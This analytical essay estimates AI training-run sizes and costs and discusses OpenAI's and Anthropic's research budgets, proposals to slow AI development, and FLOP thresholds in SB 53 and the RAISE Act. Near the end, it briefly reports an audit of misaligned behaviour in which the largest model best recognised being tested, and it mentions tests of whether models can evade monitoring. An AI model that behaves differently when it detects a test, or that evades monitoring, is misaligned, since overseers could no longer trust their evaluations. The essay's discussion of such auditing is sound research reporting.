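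Most of the money went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI trained it on 40,000–100,000 H100s for 90–165 days, at $1.50–3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12, which give a cost of $390 million, or about four fifths of the total. GPT-4o, the model behind most of ChatGPT's use at the time, cost far less to train. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 1–5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $14–69 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation.

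Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Both labs publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate the FLOP that went into each one. Denain and Wu converted these estimates to dollars 50,000 times, drawing new values for utilisation and price each time.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Final-run share | Implied cost of final runs |
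|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5bn | 9.6% | $480m |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141m | 22.6% | $32m |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216m | 12.3% | $27m |

MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share drops to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the research total still includes the experiments behind Hailuo. Z.ai's research figure covers only what it paid outside suppliers. If it also ran experiments on its own machines, its true share is lower than 12.3%.

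All three shares are in dollars. Final runs keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of the FLOP is probably higher.

The OpenAI estimate also dates from before reinforcement learning used much compute. Epoch AI assumed that turning a base model into one of OpenAI's first reasoning models added only 1–30% to the base model's compute. Labs have since put much more compute into this stage, which may have raised the final-run share. Dylan Patel's 50:10:40 split for a typical lab in 2026 implies a share of 17%, if all of the 10% for developing models for release goes to final runs. Dean's guess for the same year implies 57%, but it may include large runs that never lead to a release. A share between 5% and 25% seems reasonable for a frontier lab, though no published estimate covers any individual lab after 2024.

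### From $121 billion to one run

OpenAI's forecast to investors had $121 billion of research compute in 2028. At a final-run share of 10%, about $12 billion of that would go to final runs. An H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP per second. If it costs $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak, then

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 ÷ 2 ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

and $12 billion buys about 9 × 10^27 FLOP. Chips will be cheaper by then. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, it buys 2.2 times as much after three years, and the total rises to about 1.9 × 10^28. Epoch AI puts the improvement at 35% a year, with a 90% interval from 25% to 47%, so 30% is slightly cautious.

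Those figures assume that OpenAI spends all the money on one model. The next table varies the share and the number of equally large runs in the year. Sizes are for 2028 chips, in units of 10^27 FLOP.

| Final-run share | One run | Four runs | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 19 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 22.6% (as at MiniMax) | 43 | 11 | 4.3 |
| 57% (from Dean's guess for 2026) | 109 | 27 | 11 |

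The research budget is the same in every cell, but the largest result is over 100 times the smallest. If OpenAI still concentrates its spending as it did on GPT-4.5, the first column gives the best estimate of the size of its largest run.

Utilisation of 40% is somewhat high. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pre-training, partly because they were considering a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, which has slower memory and connections. Utilisation is lower for reinforcement learning. If half the money went to reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation and half to pre-training at 40%, the average would be 25%, and the estimate would fall from 1.9 × 10^28 to 1.2 × 10^28.

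Rents could rise instead of falling. Patel thought they could reach $25–50 million a year per megawatt, which is $3–6 per H100-hour for the mix of chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Rents that high would cancel most or all of the expected gain from better chips.

What counts as a FLOP is also somewhat ambiguous. A chip can do more operations per second if it stores each number in 8 bits instead of 16, but with less precision. Denain and Wu count 50% more FLOP for the same chip in the 8-bit format. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about compute on the forum LessWrong, says the gap will be much wider on Nvidia's Rubin chips, at 4.4-fold (reply to backslashN, 2026, in *backslashN's Shortform*). Two labs could therefore spend the same amount on the same chips in 2028 and report training runs whose FLOP counts differ several-fold.

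### The trend towards 10^29

Epoch AI extrapolates that the largest training run will reach 10^29 FLOP in 2030. If training compute grows fourfold a year until then, the largest run in 2028 would use 6 × 10^27 FLOP. At 2.9-fold growth a year, the rate needed to get from Grok 4 to 10^29 FLOP by 2030, it would use 1.2 × 10^28 FLOP. OpenAI's research budget for 2028 could cover either run if 10% of it goes to final training runs and most of that goes to one model.

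OpenAI's forecast implies about $98 billion of research compute in 2030, less than in 2028. If the amount of computing each dollar buys grows 30% a year for two more years, a tenth of that budget would buy 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP, about a quarter of the 10^29 FLOP the trend requires. To reach 10^29, OpenAI would have to spend $37 billion, or 38% of its research compute budget, on a single run. It could choose to do that. But under the investor forecast as it stood in February 2026, if OpenAI gave its largest run the same share of research compute as in 2024, that run would fall behind the trend by the end of the decade, even if there were enough chips for it.

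### How long a run can last

A lab can also enlarge a run by letting it continue for longer, up to Epoch AI's limit of about nine months.

Suppose a lab wants a model ready by a certain date. If it starts training earlier, it gets more chip time, but it has to use older chips and older methods. If progress in chips and methods compounds at a rate g, a run of length L is worth

L × e^(−gL)

Making a training run of L years 1% longer adds 1% to the chip time and loses about gL% to obsolescence, where g is the combined yearly rate of improvement in methods and chips. The two effects cancel when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third and chips give 1.35 times as much computing per dollar, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or 1.4 a year. The best length is then 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's central estimate (90%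 interval 6.1 to 14.2 months).

Runs may already have reached that length, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for the date is August 2025 to September 2029. Once they have, all growth in training compute has to come from more or better chips. Training compute has been growing 4–5-fold a year, partly because runs have become 1.4 times longer each year. Without that lengthening, growth would slow to about 2.9–3.6-fold a year, unless labs build clusters faster or spread runs over more of them.

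Faster progress makes the best training run shorter. If methods improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the formula would give a length of less than six months.

The limit wouldn't stop OpenAI from spending $12 billion on one run in 2028. At $2 an hour, that is about 6 billion H100-hours. An 8.6-month run would use just under a million H100s, about 14% of the 6.9 million that $121 billion would rent for a year. A three-month run would use 40% of them. The shorter run would be harder to arrange, because OpenAI's researchers would lose a large part of their chips for that time.

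### Anthropic's much smaller runs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its training runs had typically been much smaller than public estimates. Its chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's record of pre-training results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. backslashN quotes Kaplan as saying that many of them used "considerably less", and adds that the figure includes post-training.

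At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP costs $139 million. That is a little over 2% of the roughly $6 billion that Downing estimates Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026.

This doesn't contradict a final-run share of around 10%, because Anthropic releases many models. Ten runs just under 10^26 FLOP would cost a total of $1.4 billion, about 12% of a $12 billion annual research budget. But some of those models probably share a pre-training run, in which case counting each one in full overstates the cost. Anthropic's final-run share could therefore be well below 10%.

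"Most" also allows exceptions. Patel says pre-training Mythos took under 200 megawatts for about two months. At 40% utilisation, that is at most about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, so Mythos could be above the line. Nesov thinks Mythos and the Fable models are above it and some of the smaller Opus models are below it. The disclosure covers only released models. Anthropic's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, the last of which is its strongest. The training compute for these three isn't public.

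Kaplan's explanation is that rapid algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the essay goes further, predicting that a developer that did not limit the speed of its research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run. Kaplan nevertheless called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need a lot of it.

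At Epoch AI's rate of threefold annual progress in methods, training would become 243 times more efficient over five years. A run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2030 would then do as well as a run of 10^29 FLOP with 2025 methods. The 2030 run would need 3 × 10^27 FLOP if progress were twofold a year, and about 10^25 if it were sixfold. These numbers are rough because a method that saves compute at one scale may save less at another.

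Anthropic has some interest in people believing this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who made the same disclosure that day, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). It helps Anthropic if investors hear that before a stock market listing. But McCandlish also said that publishing the figure had a competitive downside, and Anthropic seems unlikely to have invented it, because it weakens the case for the compute the company has contracted to buy.

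Anthropic's figure of 10^26 may not apply to other labs. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model, is five times as high. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable number for its 2026 models.

### Larger runs, more runs or more experiments

Most of Anthropic's 2026 models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, while its research compute may have tripled, so it seems to have spent most of its extra research money on things other than larger final training runs. OpenAI's 2024 spending followed the same pattern.

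For example, OpenAI gained less from a bigger pre-training run than from applying a better method to a cheaper model. GPT-4.5 accounted for most of the company's spending on final training runs in the 2024 estimate. It scored 137 on Anthropic's internal version of a general capability index, while o3, a reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, scored 149. The reasoning model scored higher even though it was worse at predicting text, the task that pre-training practises.

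Spending on better methods and the size of training runs can grow together, though. A method that saves 10% of a run's compute is worth $14 million on a $139 million run and $140 million on a $1.4 billion run, so larger runs justify spending more beforehand to get them right. Labs also have to test ideas at a reasonable size to trust the results. If a lab tests 50 ideas, each with a tenth of the final run's compute, the tests cost five times as much as the run, and the final run's share is 17% whatever its size. In that case, a research budget that grows tenfold pays for a run ten times as large.

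A lab that is behind can skip some of this work. It can read published papers, train on a leading model's output, or learn from a rival's release that something is possible. Denain and Wu therefore expected such labs to devote a larger share of their compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for training. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's.

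Labs can also spend the money on more frequent runs. Anthropic's charts show new Fable or Opus models in June, August and September 2026, as well as the internal ones. Nesov suspects that both Anthropic and OpenAI are continuing to pre-train existing models and releasing versions along the way, instead of starting again each time. Fable 5.2 would then be Fable 5 with more training. If so, the number of runs depends on how a run is defined, because one long run can lead to several products.

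Training runs may still grow well beyond 10^26 FLOP, because a lab that has found better methods still gets a better model by applying them with more compute, and Anthropic will soon have far more of it. Nesov expects Anthropic's next big pre-training run to use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, after earlier guessing 6 × 10^27 in the 8-bit format. Even the smaller run would cost about $2 billion at the prices above.

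Kaplan also gave a safety reason for preferring large pre-training runs. Anthropic put four models of different sizes through the same post-training and audited them for misaligned behaviour. The audit score, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan called this result preliminary because Fable 5.2 was also the model most likely to recognise that it was being tested.

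### Proposals to slow down

Labs might also limit the size of their training runs for reasons other than money. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI models, with perplexity as the common measure (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Perplexity expresses pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Under his proposal, a lab would agree not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

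A fixed limit on loss, unlike one on FLOP, would allow less compute per training run each year, because labs need less compute to reach a given loss as methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the largest run allowed would be a third the size of the previous year's. Pre-training runs at the limit would shrink even if research budgets kept growing, so the projections in dollars could not be used to estimate their size.

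Kaplan expects that labs would spend the rest of the money on training smaller base models and applying much heavier reinforcement learning to them, which he considers more dangerous. He also pointed out that a lab could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, for instance by changing how it finishes pre-training, because customers don't pay for low loss. Loss also doesn't track capabilities consistently. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites a METR analysis that found OpenAI's loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, without a matching acceleration in capabilities.

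In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) says Kaplan would instead track a capability score after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. A linked proposal from Dario Amodei would have labs wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for their own research, but neither it nor Kaplan's measures would limit the size of a training run.

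Anthropic has already postponed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks. A six-week delay hardly affects how large the run can be, because at Epoch AI's rates of progress in chips and methods, the same money would buy only about 17% more effective compute.

A cut in research compute would have a greater effect. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that labs log every job they run, including the chip-hours used, and publish the share of their compute that goes to making models more capable. In their illustration, that share is 66% at a lab that isn't holding back and 20% at one that is, which uses another 51% to serve customers. If OpenAI applied the 20% share to the roughly $168 billion that its 2028 forecast implies for training and serving combined, research would get $34 billion instead of $121 billion. A tenth of the $34 billion would still pay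 for a training run of 5 × 10^27 FLOP, ten times the size of Grok 4's. Slowing the growth of training runs this way would therefore require a deeper cut, or one that starts before budgets have grown.

Dean and Larsen argue that their basic scheme would fail under determined cheating, but that further auditing could keep the error to about 6%. The scheme would also require agreement on which research counts as making models more capable, and much of a lab's work could be classified either way.

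### Laws that count FLOP

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP of training compute to identify frontier models. Anthropic supported SB 53 but called the threshold a starting point. By the company's own figures, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 would fall below it. McCandlish cited the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a case that a rule based only on this threshold would miss.

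Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish acknowledged that this might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the change would impose costs on smaller developers and help the richest labs. He also said the proposed threshold was about one-hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic reported that most of its own models were at less than a tenth of that figure.

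Sacks's concern about smaller developers grows more serious each year because a fixed number of FLOP keeps getting cheaper. The costs below assume the same $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, with computing per dollar improving by 30% a year.

| Threshold | Cost of a run at 2025 prices | Cost in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $14m | $4m |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139m | $37m |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1.4bn | $370m |

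By 2030, a great many companies could afford a run of 10^25 FLOP, and few of them would be near the frontier. Restricting the rule to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, would exempt most of them. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach any given ability every year, so a model can fall below a threshold that would once have covered an equally capable one. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models while missing some of the most capable ones.

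Forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold have the same problems. Epoch AI's projection of more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 depends on public estimates of training compute. If those estimates were four times too high across the industry, and compute kept growing fourfold a year, the error would be modest, with models crossing the threshold about a year later than projected. The projection would be further off for a lab that deliberately kept improving its models without enlarging its training runs, because its models might never cross the threshold.

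This problem is harder for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. backslashN worried that if 10^26 FLOP is enough for a frontier model, dangerous training could soon take place on clusters too small for anyone to watch. Another commenter concluded that a pause couldn't last as long as its designers had hoped. Nesov was less alarmed. He estimated that even with the newest methods, a model as good as Fable 5 would take around 10^26 FLOP, and better ones would take more. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or 32,000 chips running for three months. A cluster that size is still conspicuous, though far smaller than those the leading labs now operate.

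Lawmakers could base the threshold on a developer's total research compute instead of the size of its individual runs. Anthropic's research spending of about $12 billion a year would buy up to 9 × 10^27 FLOP, nearly 90 times the threshold in SB 53. The regulator wouldn't need to know where one run ends and the next begins, or which run produced which model. Such a rule would reliably identify labs that advance the frontier, but not those close behind. MiniMax's research compute for an entire year cost $141 million, enough for only about 10^26 FLOP.
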